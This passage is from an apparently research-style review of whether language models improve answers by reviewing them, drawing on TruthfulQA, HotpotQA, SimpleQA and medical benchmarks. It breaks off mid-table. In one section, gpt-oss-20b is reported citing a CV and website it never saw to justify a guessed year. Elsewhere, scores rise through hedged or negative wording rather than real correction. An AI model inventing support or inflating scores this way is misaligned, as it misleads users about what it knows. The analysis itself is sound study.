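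Asking the model to find problems sometimes worked better than a neutral prompt. On MMLU questions about logic and physics, it raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 44.0% to 48.5%, while the neutral prompt raised it only to 44.9%.

The argument about temperature concerns the critique's verdict on the answer. Suppose a model has an 80% probability of judging its answer right and a 20% probability of judging it wrong. It will reject the answer 20% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 6% of the time at 0.5, and never at zero. If the more likely verdict is usually correct, randomness can only make the critique less accurate.

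Liu and colleagues kept GPT-3.5 Turbo's first answers to CommonsenseQA fixed and varied the temperature only during review. With a neutral review prompt, accuracy changed by +0.1 points at a temperature of 0, −0.5 at 0.5, −2.4 at 1.0 and −3.5 at 1.5. The wording of the prompt had a larger effect. Asking the model to find problems lowered accuracy by 9.6 points even at a temperature of 0.

GPT-4 Turbo gained 3.5 points (seven questions out of 200) at zero temperature, but its first answers in that run were unusually weak, at 81.0%. When the researchers generated new first answers at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2, these scored between 84.5% and 86.5%, and review changed the number of correct answers by at most one.

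Other studies suggest that zero temperature is neither necessary nor sufficient to avoid losses in accuracy. Laban and colleagues used the equivalent of zero temperature and still found large losses. Yang and colleagues sampled answers at the models' default temperatures, and found that simply asking again raised accuracy in 46 of their 66 combinations of model and test and lowered it in 18.

Those 18 losses, and the loss with Zhang's neutral prompt on BoolQ, are evidence against Liu and colleagues' claim that neutral prompts bring out a "universal" ability to self-correct. Neutral wording prevents much of the damage that a request to find problems can cause, but mostly because the model keeps more of its answers, including many wrong ones.

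## Why questions about common misconceptions gain

When ChatGPT reviewed its TruthfulQA answers, its BLEURT score rose by 6.0 points. Three explanations are plausible. ChatGPT may repeat popular falsehoods at first and identify them as false when it checks. Li and colleagues speculate that it may have had more wrong answers to correct than on HotpotQA. Or reviewing may change the wording of the answers and raise the score without correcting any misconceptions.

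### How hedging can raise the score

Lin and colleagues' automatic measures count a model's answer as true if it is more similar to the closest true reference answer than to the closest false one. Rouge-1 similarity is usually twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. BLEURT depends less on exact wording.

One question is what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. A true reference answer is "Nothing in particular happens if you crack your knuckles a lot." Suppose the closest false reference is GPT-3's answer, "If you crack your knuckles a lot, you may develop arthritis." The table gives the Rouge-1 similarities for a first answer and a revision, both invented.

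| Answer | Similarity to true reference | Similarity to false reference | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| You may develop arthritis. | 0.13 | 0.53 | False |
| I am not sure what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. | 0.67 | 0.58 | True |

The revision shares eight words with the true reference and seven with the false one. The extra word is "happens", which the model could have copied from the question. A human grader would also accept the revision, because it contains no false claims. But it shows no new knowledge, and only a separate score for informativeness would reveal that.

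Something similar happened with GPT-3 when Lin and colleagues used a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. The share of answers that human graders judged true rose from 20.4% to 58.1%, but the share judged both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%. So about nine-tenths of the gain came from uninformative answers. BLEURT agreed with the human graders on 94.1% of the answers to this prompt, so it must have counted most of the uninformative ones as true.

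A request for a critique might have the same effect on ChatGPT. This is far from certain, because ChatGPT is a later model trained to follow instructions, and it may not answer "I don't know" as readily as GPT-3 did.

### Were the first answers really worse?

The second explanation depends on ChatGPT getting many TruthfulQA questions wrong at first. BLEURT is too inaccurate a measure for ChatGPT's score of 66.8 to show that a third of its answers were false.

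Lin and colleagues had a person answer 250 of the questions and judged 94% of the answers true. BLEURT matched their judgments on only 72.1% of the answers. Since only 6% were false, most of the mismatches must have been true answers that BLEURT counted as false. BLEURT would therefore have given the person a score between 66% and 78%.

ChatGPT scored 66.8 before review and 72.8 after, and both scores fall within that range. So its first answers could have been true much more often than their score suggests. Some of the gain could also come from ChatGPT rewording already true answers in ways that brought them closer to a true reference.

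LLaMA-2's results were split between the two tests despite similar baselines, which is weak evidence against this explanation. A better test would compare two groups of questions within the benchmark. Lin and colleagues filtered 437 questions against GPT-3 and wrote the other 380 without this filter. If a low baseline causes the gain, and the filtered questions are also harder for ChatGPT, reflection should help more on them. Li and colleagues don't report the two groups separately.

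### What the critics of TruthfulQA found

Published criticism of TruthfulQA has focused on its multiple-choice versions, but much of it concerns the reference answers, which the open-ended version also uses. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. In response, *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* introduced an update to the benchmark with one true and one false answer per question. Where possible, the update uses false answers similar in format and length to the true ones.

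The new version still has the problem. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple classifier on six features of an answer's wording, including length, hedging and the number of negative words. Without access to the questions, it correctly labelled 68.9% of answers as true or false, compared with 50% for guessing.

Most of the signal came from negation. Removing the negation features lowered accuracy to 58.2%, while removing the hedging feature lowered it only to 68.0%. About 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones, and the word "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones.

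This suggests a different version of the wording explanation, in which denial matters more than hedging. If a critique makes ChatGPT say "no" or "nothing" more often, its answers will look more like the true reference answers. They will often be true as well, because TruthfulQA asks about things people tend to get wrong and, as Namjoo and colleagues point out, a negative answer is often appropriate. A model could therefore do better by giving more negative answers in general, without identifying which beliefs are false. No one seems to have measured whether reflection makes answers more negative.

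### Reviewing multiple-choice answers

A multiple-choice test avoids the problem of wording, since the model has to choose one of the options. *On the Intersection of Self-Correction and Trust in Language Models* (Krishna, 2023) reports such a test on almost the same version of ChatGPT that Li and colleagues used. For the review, Krishna prompted the model to evaluate the facts behind its answer, correct any errors, and keep the answer if it found none.

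Accuracy fell sharply in the first review, when about 45% of answers went from right to wrong and about 15% went from wrong to right. These appear to be shares of all questions, which would mean a loss of about 30 percentage points. Either way, the corruption rate was at least about 45%.

Krishna nevertheless concludes that self-correction can improve truthfulness. This conclusion rests on a cumulative score, which counts a question as correct if the model chose the right option in any round. Such a score can't fall as rounds are added, and within five rounds random guessing, scored the same way, overtook one of the model's two cumulative scores.

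If ChatGPT could reliably recognise popular falsehoods, it should have done well on this test, which listed the true answer among the options. The result is evidence against the recognition explanation and for the wording explanation. But one of Krishna's examples suggests that the test may underestimate the model's knowledge.

When asked "How come Canada is a part of the UK?", the model first chose the correct option, that Canada is independent. After reviewing its answer, it switched to the option that Canada is part of the United Kingdom, even though it wrote that Canada is not. It returned to the correct option in the next round, then chose another wrong one. On the open-ended test, a human grader would probably have accepted most of the explanation that came with the wrong choice. The model seems to have had the correct fact throughout and changed its option because of the prompt.

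The first prompts also differed. Krishna asked the model to think step by step and avoid factual errors, whereas Li and colleagues gave it only the question. Huang and colleagues found that self-correction does worse when the first prompt is already informative. Some of the gain on the open-ended test may come from the model being told for the first time, in the critique request, that accuracy matters.

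Asking a model to check its facts doesn't generally help with factual questions either. Zhang found that always accepting the revised answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ. BoolQ doesn't target misconceptions and its prompts include the relevant text, so this result does little to explain why self-review helps on TruthfulQA.

### When recognising an error is enough

Detecting an error could be unusually useful on TruthfulQA. A model that has said knuckle cracking causes arthritis can correct the error by denying the claim. If it is uncertain, it can say that it doesn't know and still get credit for truthfulness. Detecting an error helps less in mathematics, because the model still has to find the right number, which GPT-3.5 usually failed to do in Li's experiment.

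There is little direct evidence that models recognise their own falsehoods on this test. The result of Jiang and colleagues' selection test is evidence against this, though writing a critique might bring out knowledge that simply choosing an answer doesn't.

Chain-of-Verification, a method from 2023, looks for errors in a more targeted way. Stav and colleagues describe it as replacing free-form critique with structured verification questions. For the knuckle answer, the model might generate the question "What causes arthritis?" and answer it before revising. If the model answers that question in a separate call that leaves out its first answer, it can't simply repeat or justify what it wrote.

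Self-review should help most when a model has learned a fact but the original question prompts it to repeat a myth. "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?" suggests that something happens, but "What causes arthritis?" doesn't mention knuckles. If the model has learned the myth as fact, both questions may lead to the same error.

Chain-of-Verification also did well on HotpotQA in Tie and colleagues' comparison, so it may help with more than misconceptions. Comparing it with a plain reflection prompt on TruthfulQA would be a good test of the recognition explanation, particularly if people graded the answers.

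### Biased and harmful answers

Self-correction of biased or harmful text resembles the TruthfulQA case, because a model can often improve its answer by dropping a claim or phrase it picked up from human writing. But the prompts used to correct bias or harm usually include the standard the answer should meet, such as avoiding stereotypes.

Krishna also had ChatGPT complete sentences that tended to lead to offensive text, then asked it for a less toxic completion. In the low-temperature run, average toxicity fell from 0.31 to 0.18 on an automatic toxicity scorer after one revision. About 70% of completions became less toxic and about 10% became more toxic. Krishna takes this as a sign that models are nearly flawless at judging toxicity, but the request told the model which way to change its text, so the model could make the text less toxic without judging the first version.

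In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Guangliang Liu (not the Liu who tested neutral prompts), Mao and colleagues (2025) repeated such instructions for up to ten rounds. Scores improved and then levelled off on all six tasks, including bias, toxicity and resistance to prompts that try to bypass a model's safeguards. They argue that the instructions activate moral concepts inside the model, which makes its answers less variable and its performance stable.

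On the multiple-choice bias test, performance peaked in the first round and then stayed the same. In that round, the researchers attached the instruction to the original question, so the model had no earlier answer to review. The whole gain therefore came from a better first prompt. Toxicity took about six rounds to level off, so later rounds seemed to help there.

The stable state also depended on the instructions. When the researchers inserted immoral instructions in rounds 2, 5 and 8, the model's internal state immediately became more toxic, even after rounds of moral instructions. This looks more like following the latest instruction than finding and correcting a mistake. *On the Intrinsic Self-Correction Capability of LLMs* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, left out reasoning tasks because of the dispute over whether self-correction works on them.

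Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024), also led by Guangliang Liu, reach a more sceptical conclusion in *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*. Self-correction clearly raised the scores. On questions about age stereotypes, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 58.6% to 87.0% with self-correction instructions, and to 99.3% when it also wrote out its reasoning.

The researchers then tested whether the models could tell better answers from worse ones. They showed a model two of its own completions from the same series of revisions and asked which was less toxic. The model chose correctly less often than self-correction had reduced toxicity. They conclude that a model can improve its text without recognising which version is better. The evidence is reasonable but not conclusive, because two completions from the same series may be almost equally toxic and hard to rank.

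The bias test has the same weakness as TruthfulQA's truthfulness score. Liu, Qi and colleagues used only questions that don't contain enough information to answer them, so the correct answer is always "unknown". A model that always answered "unknown" would score 100%. Telling a model not to rely on stereotypes makes that answer more likely, even if it hasn't detected any bias in its first response.

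These studies make the recognition explanation less necessary, since scores can rise a great deal without recognition. But they don't show that the TruthfulQA gain arose the same way. Li and colleagues asked only for a critique and named no standard.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The wording explanation currently has the most support. It fits the loss on multiple-choice questions, the known weaknesses of the automatic measures, and GPT-3's many uninformative answers. Recognition may still contribute, because the multiple-choice prompt could have led ChatGPT to abandon answers it could identify as correct. A low baseline would increase the gain from any real corrections, but it can't explain the sharp drop in accuracy on the multiple-choice test.

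Each explanation predicts a different pattern of results in three fairly simple tests:

| Test | Recognition | Low baseline | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| People grade whether answers are both true and informative | Score rises after review | Score rises after review | Little or no change |
| The model makes its answer more cautious without checking it, scored automatically | Smaller gain than from review | Smaller gain than from review | About the same gain as from review |
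| People grade misconception questions and ordinary questions with the same baseline accuracy | Misconceptions gain more | Both gain equally | Neither gains |

The experiment should also include popular beliefs that are true, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. If reviewing makes the model deny these, it has become more sceptical without getting better at recognising falsehoods. Namjoo and colleagues have built a related test of 131 answer pairs in which the false answer has the negation, hedging and length typical of TruthfulQA's true answers. A model that prefers that style would do worse on these pairs after a review, while one that recognises falsehoods would do better.

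The first test would be the most informative and wouldn't take much work. Grading the answers to all 817 TruthfulQA questions before and after review would require 1,634 judgments, fewer than the 3,000 needed to grade answers to 1,000 HotpotQA questions under Li and colleagues' three conditions.

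## Why multi-hop and factual recall questions lose

Denying a myth can be enough to correct an answer on TruthfulQA, but on HotpotQA the revision has to name the right fact. In an open-book test, where the prompt includes the passages, the reviewing model may pick the wrong facts or join them badly. In a closed-book test, rereading an answer can't supply a fact that the model never learned. The HotpotQA loss that Li and colleagues reported came from an open-book test, while the smaller losses that Huang and colleagues reported came from closed-book tests.

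Most of the evidence on these failures comes from studies that vary how long a model reasons before it answers. Longer reasoning and reflection both give the model more of its own text to build on, but in reflection the model also has to look for faults in a finished answer. These studies can therefore show how extra reasoning goes wrong, but not how often a reflection prompt causes the same failures.

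### Losing the way between passages

In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025) had people read the reasoning of six models on open-book questions and mark where it went wrong. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and four smaller models trained on R1's output. The questions came from HotpotQA and two similar datasets, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. MuSiQue is the hardest of the three, with 20 passages per question and up to four hops.

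A hop here is a step in which the model takes evidence from a new passage. The researchers sorted each answer into one of seven categories by comparing its hops with those the question requires. The examples below are invented and use the question about the nationality of Miller's wife.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Right number of hops, all correct | Reads about MacColl, then about Seeger |
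| Right number, some wrong | Reads about MacColl, then about an unrelated singer |
| Too few, all correct | Works out that Miller was MacColl and stops |
| Too few, some wrong | Uses only a passage about a different Miller |
| Too many, extra hops at the end | Reaches "American", then reads about British folk music |
| Too many, extra hops earlier | Reads about other singers before reaching Seeger |
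| Question misread | Looks for Miller's own nationality |

Extra hops were the most persistent error across models and datasets, and they were most common on HotpotQA. The researchers attribute this to HotpotQA's dense passages and distractors. They also marked an answer as overthinking if it spent time on useless details from the right passages or checked the same thing more than twice.

| Model | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue |
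|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.7% | 22.1% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 18.7% | 27.9% | 53.3% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 12.0% | 19.1% | 41.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 28.0% | 30.9% | 50.0% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 29.3% | 41.2% | 48.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 41.3% | 26.5% | 61.7% |

These percentages are consistent with samples of 75, 68 and 60 questions, so small differences between models could easily be due to chance. The rise on MuSiQue is much less likely to be, since the gap between HotpotQA and MuSiQue for DeepSeek R1 is more than four standard errors.

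Longer chains went wrong more often. The smallest Llama model followed the required path exactly on 53% of two-hop questions, 16% of three-hop questions and 9% of four-hop questions. If every hop had the same independent chance of success, 53% for two hops would imply about 39% for three and 28% for four, so the rate fell faster than the extra hops alone would explain. However, the four-hop figures for several models are all consistent with a sample of only 11 questions, so the 9% may represent a single answer.

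The number of hops alone doesn't determine whether a model goes wrong either. One type of question in 2Wiki asks whether the directors of two films come from the same country, which takes four passages to answer. All six models followed the right path on 94–100% of these questions. Each passage names the person to look up next, so the path is easy to follow.

Yadav and colleagues call overthinking a systematic cause of wrong answers, and say that on HotpotQA and 2Wiki it almost always led to a wrong answer. Their 2Wiki results seem to conflict with this. They describe the final answers as nearly perfect, yet at least 19% of every model's answers involved overthinking. If almost all of those had been wrong, no model could have scored much above 81%. Perhaps most wrong answers involved overthinking, which is a weaker claim. Hard questions may also cause both the overthinking and the error.

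Their finding about the position of extra hops is more useful for understanding reflection. Irrelevant hops early in the reasoning were associated with more wrong answers than irrelevant hops at the end. A detour in a review comes after the first answer, but it is already in the prompt when the model answers again, so it is more like an early hop than a late one.

### One failure, step by step

Yadav and colleagues' paper includes the sample question "Who is the grandchild of Dambar Shah?" In one passage, Dambar Shah is the father of Krishna Shah, and in another, Krishna Shah is the father of Rudra Shah. Suppose that in a third passage, Rudra Shah has a son called Prithvipati. Here is an invented example of how a review could then go wrong.

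1. The initial answer follows Dambar to Krishna to Rudra and gives "Rudra Shah", which is right.
2. The critique looks for something the answer missed and finds the third passage. It adds that Rudra was the father of Prithvipati, which is true but unnecessary.
3. The critique now has a chain of four names. It counts again, starts from Krishna by mistake, and concludes that Rudra is only the son.
4. The revision gives "Prithvipati Shah".

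Every fact in the critique comes from the passages. The extra hop caused no error until the model counted the generations again, and it could miscount them only because the review had reopened a step that was already settled.

Errors like this are hard to spot even for a model that only has to check answers. Yadav and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini the passages, the answers and the same guidelines as the human annotators. It agreed with the annotators on 65–76% of the HotpotQA answers, depending on which model wrote them, and on 47–78% of the MuSiQue answers.

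### What reviews did to HotpotQA answers

Zhang and colleagues, who challenged models with "Are you sure?" on BoolQ, also tested ordinary reflection on 100 open-book HotpotQA questions. The model wrote feedback on each answer, right or wrong, and then refined the answer. The last two columns are calculated from the accuracy figures and corruption rates they report.

| Model | Right before | Right after | Right turned wrong | Wrong turned right |
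|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61 | 55 | 12 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 67 | 65 | 12 | 10 |
| o1-mini | 66 | 66 | 6 | 6 |

No model gained, which agrees with the 2024 result, but there were so few questions that chance could explain all of the net changes. GPT-4o fixed 30% of its wrong answers, while GPT-3.5 fixed 15%. GPT-4o still lost two points because it also changed 18% of its right answers to wrong ones, and it had started with twice as many right answers as wrong ones. The reasoning model, o1-mini, changed half as many right answers to wrong ones as GPT-4o did.

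### Joining facts is a separate skill

A model can answer each step of a multi-hop question correctly and still get the full question wrong. *Omanic* (2026) splits multi-hop questions into single steps and tests models on both the steps and the full questions. When models got every step right, they answered only about 60% of the full questions correctly when asked for a direct answer.

Written reasoning should help here, and there is some evidence that it does. In *Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning with a Multi-hop Reasoning Perspective* (2025), turning on reasoning mode made little difference to how well Qwen-3 models answered questions about single facts, but made them much better at the question that combined those facts. But *FReM* (2025) found that methods using long reasoning chose the wrong reasoning skill more often on HotpotQA, which it attributes to longer chains being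 more likely to go off track.

These results are compatible if a model needs enough reasoning to connect the passages but gains nothing from more. In the 2024 experiment, however, the critique gave the model its first chance to write out the connection, and accuracy still fell. Asking the model to criticise an answer that was usually right is a more likely cause of the drop than the extra length.

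### Longer reasoning from memory

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on closed-book questions. It tested 14 reasoning models on 800 obscure factual questions from SimpleQA, 600 questions from FACTS Parametric that resemble web searches, and all 824 questions from FRAMES, many of which are multi-hop. Most of the models were told to answer only if sure and otherwise to say "I don't know".

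The researchers lengthened the reasoning through each model's effort setting or token budget. With five open models, they inserted the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop reasoning. Of the three methods, this is the closest to a reflection prompt. Those models' accuracy went up and down without a clear trend.

The other two methods barely changed accuracy either. OpenAI's o4-mini used over eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort, but its accuracy hardly changed on any test. GPT-5 gained a few points on FRAMES between low and medium effort, but no more at high effort. The two Gemini 2.5 models did improve with larger budgets, mostly because the smallest budgets had cut their reasoning short.

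Wrong answers often became more common. The share of SimpleQA questions answered wrongly rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. It fell by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and by over 12 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

These changes mostly reflect how willing the model was to answer. Suppose a model attempts 40 questions out of 100 and gets 20 right. If longer reasoning leads it to attempt 60 and it still gets 20 right, its accuracy is unchanged but its wrong answers double. Something similar happened with gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA. At low effort, it had declined to answer 95% of the questions it newly got wrong at high effort. Grok-3 mini showed the opposite pattern. In 93% of the cases where it stopped giving a wrong answer, it declined to answer instead.

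The same mechanism may not apply to reflection on HotpotQA or TruthfulQA, where the model has usually already given an answer. A review can turn "I don't know" into a wrong answer only if the first prompt allowed "I don't know".

### Inventing support for a guess

Zhao and colleagues publish some of gpt-oss-20b's reasoning, which shows how the model became confident enough to answer. One question was when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, an artificial intelligence society (the correct year is 1993). At low effort, the model tried a few years and did not answer. At high effort, it proposed 2008, 2004 and 2005, then began to favour 2005. It described an entry on his CV and a list on the society's website, although it had no access to either, and ended up "fairly sure".

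One multi-hop question from FRAMES asks for the main villain of a game that the developer of *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands* released ten years before *Wonderlands*. The model got the first hop wrong, dating *Wonderlands* to 2024 instead of 2022. It correctly subtracted ten and arrived at a *Borderlands* game from 2014. The right game was *Borderlands 2*, from 2012, whose villain is Handsome Jack. The model then invented a plot for the 2014 game about an alien ship called the Ark, and spent most of its reasoning deciding whether the main villain was the Ark or a robot it had also invented. At low effort, the model had made the same dating mistake but declined to answer.

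Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias. As further evidence, they report that gpt-oss-20b's wrong answers to SimpleQA questions first appeared 46% of the way through its reasoning at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. So at high effort, the model did most of its reasoning after the wrong answer had appeared. This doesn't mean it guessed sooner. The high-effort reasoning was eight times as long on average, and at that length, 17% of it is about three times as many tokens as 46% of the low-effort reasoning.

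A reflection prompt starts the model with a wrong answer already in its context. The model might invent support for that answer or abandon it for another guess, but either way it has no better information than before.

### The limit on what computation can add

Zhao and colleagues support their results with an argument from information theory. They consider facts that can't be worked out from other facts, such as a stranger's birthday, and treat every possible answer as equally likely in advance. A model can get information about the right answer only from its training data.

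The paper then defines a broad class of methods in which a program sends queries to a fixed model, may base each query on earlier replies, and computes a final answer from all the replies. Because nothing else enters the process, the final answer can't carry more information about the truth than the trained model does. This class includes intrinsic self-correction, because a critique and a revision are two more queries.

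A standard result called Fano's inequality turns this into a minimum error rate. If there are m possible answers and the model holds I bits of information about the right one, then

error rate ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ m

With 1,024 possible answers, log₂ m is 10. A model with no information about the answer must be wrong at least 90% of the time, however often it reviews its answer. With 5 bits of information, the minimum error rate falls to 40%, and with 9 bits or more the formula sets no minimum.

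A review can't make up for knowledge missing from the trained model, but it may still have room to improve a first answer that doesn't use all the knowledge the model contains. This limit doesn't apply to open-book questions, because the prompt contains the facts, so it can't explain the loss that Li and colleagues found. Nor does it imply that a review will make answers worse.

### Facts that are stored but hard to recall

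Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) report in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that models store quite a lot of facts they don't reliably recall when questioned. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could produce it when given the text that precedes it in the original article. They counted it as known only if the model could also produce it in answer to ordinary questions, worded in different ways and asked in both directions.

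GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but couldn't directly recall about a quarter to a third of them. Reasoning before answering let models trained to reason recover 40–65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall directly, but only about 5–20% of the facts they hadn't stored. These facts are fairly prominent, and the share stored would probably be lower for SimpleQA's obscure ones.

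Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied why reasoning helps with questions that have no steps to work through. Part of the benefit came from extra computation alone. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, the model scored 26.2% on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. Beyond about 2,000 tokens, more filler made results worse.

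The rest came mainly from recalling related facts. The model gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when it answered directly. It gave the right name after listing the kings in order, and also when the researchers gave it that list with the tenth king removed.

A review could help recall in the same way if the critique brings up related facts, but it could also do harm, because the model may make those facts up. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in the model's reasoning against web searches. When all of them were correct, 41.4% of final answers were right, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Some of that gap arises because the model gets more facts and more answers wrong on hard questions, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

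These gains don't contradict the flat results for longer reasoning, because the comparisons have different baselines. Zhao and colleagues also compared little or no reasoning with short reasoning, usually a few hundred tokens.

| Model | Test | Right, without | Right, with | Wrong, without | Wrong, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | SimpleQA | 20.1 | 41.4 | 24.5 | 14.9 |
| GPT-5 | FRAMES | 14.6 | 64.9 | 10.4 | 15.4 |
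| Gemini 2.5 Flash | SimpleQA | 12.6 | 22.4 | 29.1 | 48.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | SimpleQA | 23.0 | 25.9 | 37.5 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | SimpleQA | 3.8 | 3.3 | 77.1 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | FRAMES | 8.3 | 17.0 | 64.3 | 37.4 |

GPT-5 gained on FRAMES partly because it attempted more questions with reasoning. Without reasoning, it declined 75% of them. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted also rose, from 58% without reasoning to 81% with it. Qwen3-8B gained nothing on SimpleQA, probably because such a small model has stored few of the facts it needs.

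The first stretch of reasoning therefore provides most of the benefit. A review seems most likely to help recall when the model gave its first answer without reasoning, although none of these experiments gave the model a finished answer to review.

### Where more reasoning improved multi-hop answers

Zhang, Bjerva and Biswas (2025) report a more positive result in *Scaling Reasoning can Improve Factuality in Large Language Models*. They trained Qwen2.5 models on reasoning written by stronger models, some of it guided by facts from a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts). They tested the models on six sets of complex questions, mostly without giving them passages to read, and report that extra computation raised accuracy by 2–8%.

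Their findings on length look much like the Gemini results. Accuracy rose as they raised the reasoning limit from 256 to 2,048 tokens and then levelled off. The stronger models had typically needed 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per question, so the lower limits would have cut many answers short.

The study's evidence on sampling several answers is weaker. One measure counts a question as correct if any sample is right, but a user without the answer key can't tell which sample that is. The other measure is a majority vote, which did best with two samples and then declined. But the study counts ties as correct, and two different answers always tie, so with two samples the vote also needs only one right answer. *Follow the Path*, a later version of the study, reports gains of 6–14 points, but it also counts a question as correct if any sample is right.

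Extra steps help more clearly when they bring in new facts. In *Inference Scaled GraphRAG* (2025), a model used a knowledge graph to answer multi-hop questions, and taking more steps improved its scores on the harder questions by 18.8% on average. In the clearest comparison, Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on 200 questions that require obscure information and found that more reasoning helped only when a search tool gave the model external feedback. With the tool, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without it, nearly 20 times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged and raised wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

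### Medical questions

*Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* (Zhan, Cui and Zhang, 2026) tested a reflection prompt on three sets of multiple-choice questions. MedQA has 1,273 questions from US medical licensing exams, HeadQA has 244 from Spanish specialist exams, and PubMedQA has 500 about the findings of research papers. The model first reasoned step by step and answered. A second prompt then asked it to check for factual errors or logical flaws, and either accept its answer or write a new one. The model could repeat this check up to ten times.

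| Test | Model | Before | After | Approximate change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | GPT-4o | 87.8 | 88.8 | +13 |
| MedQA | GPT-4o mini | 74.8 | 76.0 | +15 |
| HeadQA | GPT-4o | 91.4 | 90.6 | −2 |
| HeadQA | GPT-4o mini | 79.1 | 79.1 | 0 |
| PubMedQA | GPT-4o | 70.8 | 69.0 | −9 |
| PubMedQA | GPT-4o mini | 71.6 | 69.6 | −10 |

GPT-4o rated more than 85% of its first answers as satisfactory on every test, so reflection could raise or lower its scores only a little. Zhan and colleagues report no significance tests. GPT-4o's loss on PubMedQA would be statistically significant only if about 21 or fewer answers had switched between right and wrong, and the paper doesn't give that number.

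If the pattern is real, baseline accuracy doesn't explain it. GPT-4o gained on MedQA, where it started at 88%, and lost on PubMedQA, where it started at 71%. Zhan and colleagues suggest that MedQA questions need several steps of clinical reasoning, so reviewing the answer can catch a mistake, while errors on PubMedQA come from misreading or underusing the evidence. That would make MedQA a multi-step test on which reflection helps, unlike HotpotQA, where it hurts. One difference is that the first answer on MedQA included written reasoning that the model could check.

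## Which features of a task predict help or harm

Baseline accuracy does not seem to explain GPT-4o's mixed results on medical questions. Researchers have proposed other predictors, including how hard the questions are, how much reasoning they require and how easy the answers are to check.

### Response accuracy and difficulty

Li and colleagues looked for predictors within HotpotQA. They grouped its questions by response accuracy, which is the share of a question's sampled answers that are right, and by the dataset's own grades of easy, medium and hard. With four sampled answers per question, ChatGPT's results were:

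| Grade | Reflection helped | Reflection did not help |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | When most but not all answers were wrong | In all other cases |
| Medium | When most or all answers were wrong | Usually when half or more were right, though not at three out of four |
| Hard | In most cases up to three right out of four | When all four were right |

On hard questions, then, the harm came from those that ChatGPT had already answered correctly four times out of four.

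Part of this pattern is unavoidable. A review can do little harm when every candidate answer is wrong and cannot improve the result when every candidate is right, so there must be a point in between where it switches from helping to harming. Only the position of that point is informative, and it was hard to locate because ChatGPT rarely got easy questions mostly wrong.

Li and colleagues used prompts that contained more wrong answers. These had ten candidate answers per question, some based on altered passages. Reflection stopped helping once about 50% of the candidates were correct on hard questions, 30% on medium ones and 20% on easy ones. With four correct candidates out of ten, reflection tended to help on hard questions and do harm on easy ones.

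Difficulty may not be the only reason for these differences. Suppose the correct answer is "American", and of ten candidate answers, three are "American", two are "British" and the other five are each a different nationality. "American" is the most common answer at only 30% accuracy, so critiques that lead the model away from the most common answer will do harm. If all seven wrong candidates were "British", the same critiques would help. The accuracy at which critiques switch from helping to harming therefore depends on how varied the wrong answers are, which could differ between easy and hard questions.

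The paper is also unclear about which passages ChatGPT saw when it wrote the critiques. The main text implies it saw the originals, but according to an appendix, it wrote the critiques from the altered passages. If ChatGPT saw a passage that calls Peggy Seeger British, it would probably accept "British" in its critique.

LLaMA-2 followed ChatGPT's pattern with four candidates, but its input limit was too short to fit ten. Mixtral did not follow that pattern. Reflecting on its own four answers did not improve its accuracy at any level of difficulty or response accuracy. With altered passages, reflection helped in a few cases, such as easy questions with no right candidates, but mostly did harm.

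### Tasks with answers that are easy to check

In June 2026, Stav and colleagues compared different kinds of task by testing five models on six benchmarks, all at zero temperature. They suggest a second pass can help by checking an answer against explicit rules, going through difficult reasoning again, or giving a second opinion on a move in a word game.

The clearest example of an easily checked task is Boolean satisfiability (SAT). The model gets a list of clauses such as "x1 is true, or x15 is true, or x19 is false" and must set every variable to true or false so that all the clauses hold. One example in the paper has 19 variables and 40 clauses. It has 524,288 possible settings, but checking one only requires going through the 40 clauses.

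The other benchmarks were BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), the text-only multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, a set of expert-level questions), and the games Wordle, Hangman and Codenames. In Codenames, the model gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to three target words and away from three decoys. The table shows scores before and after review.

| Benchmark | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
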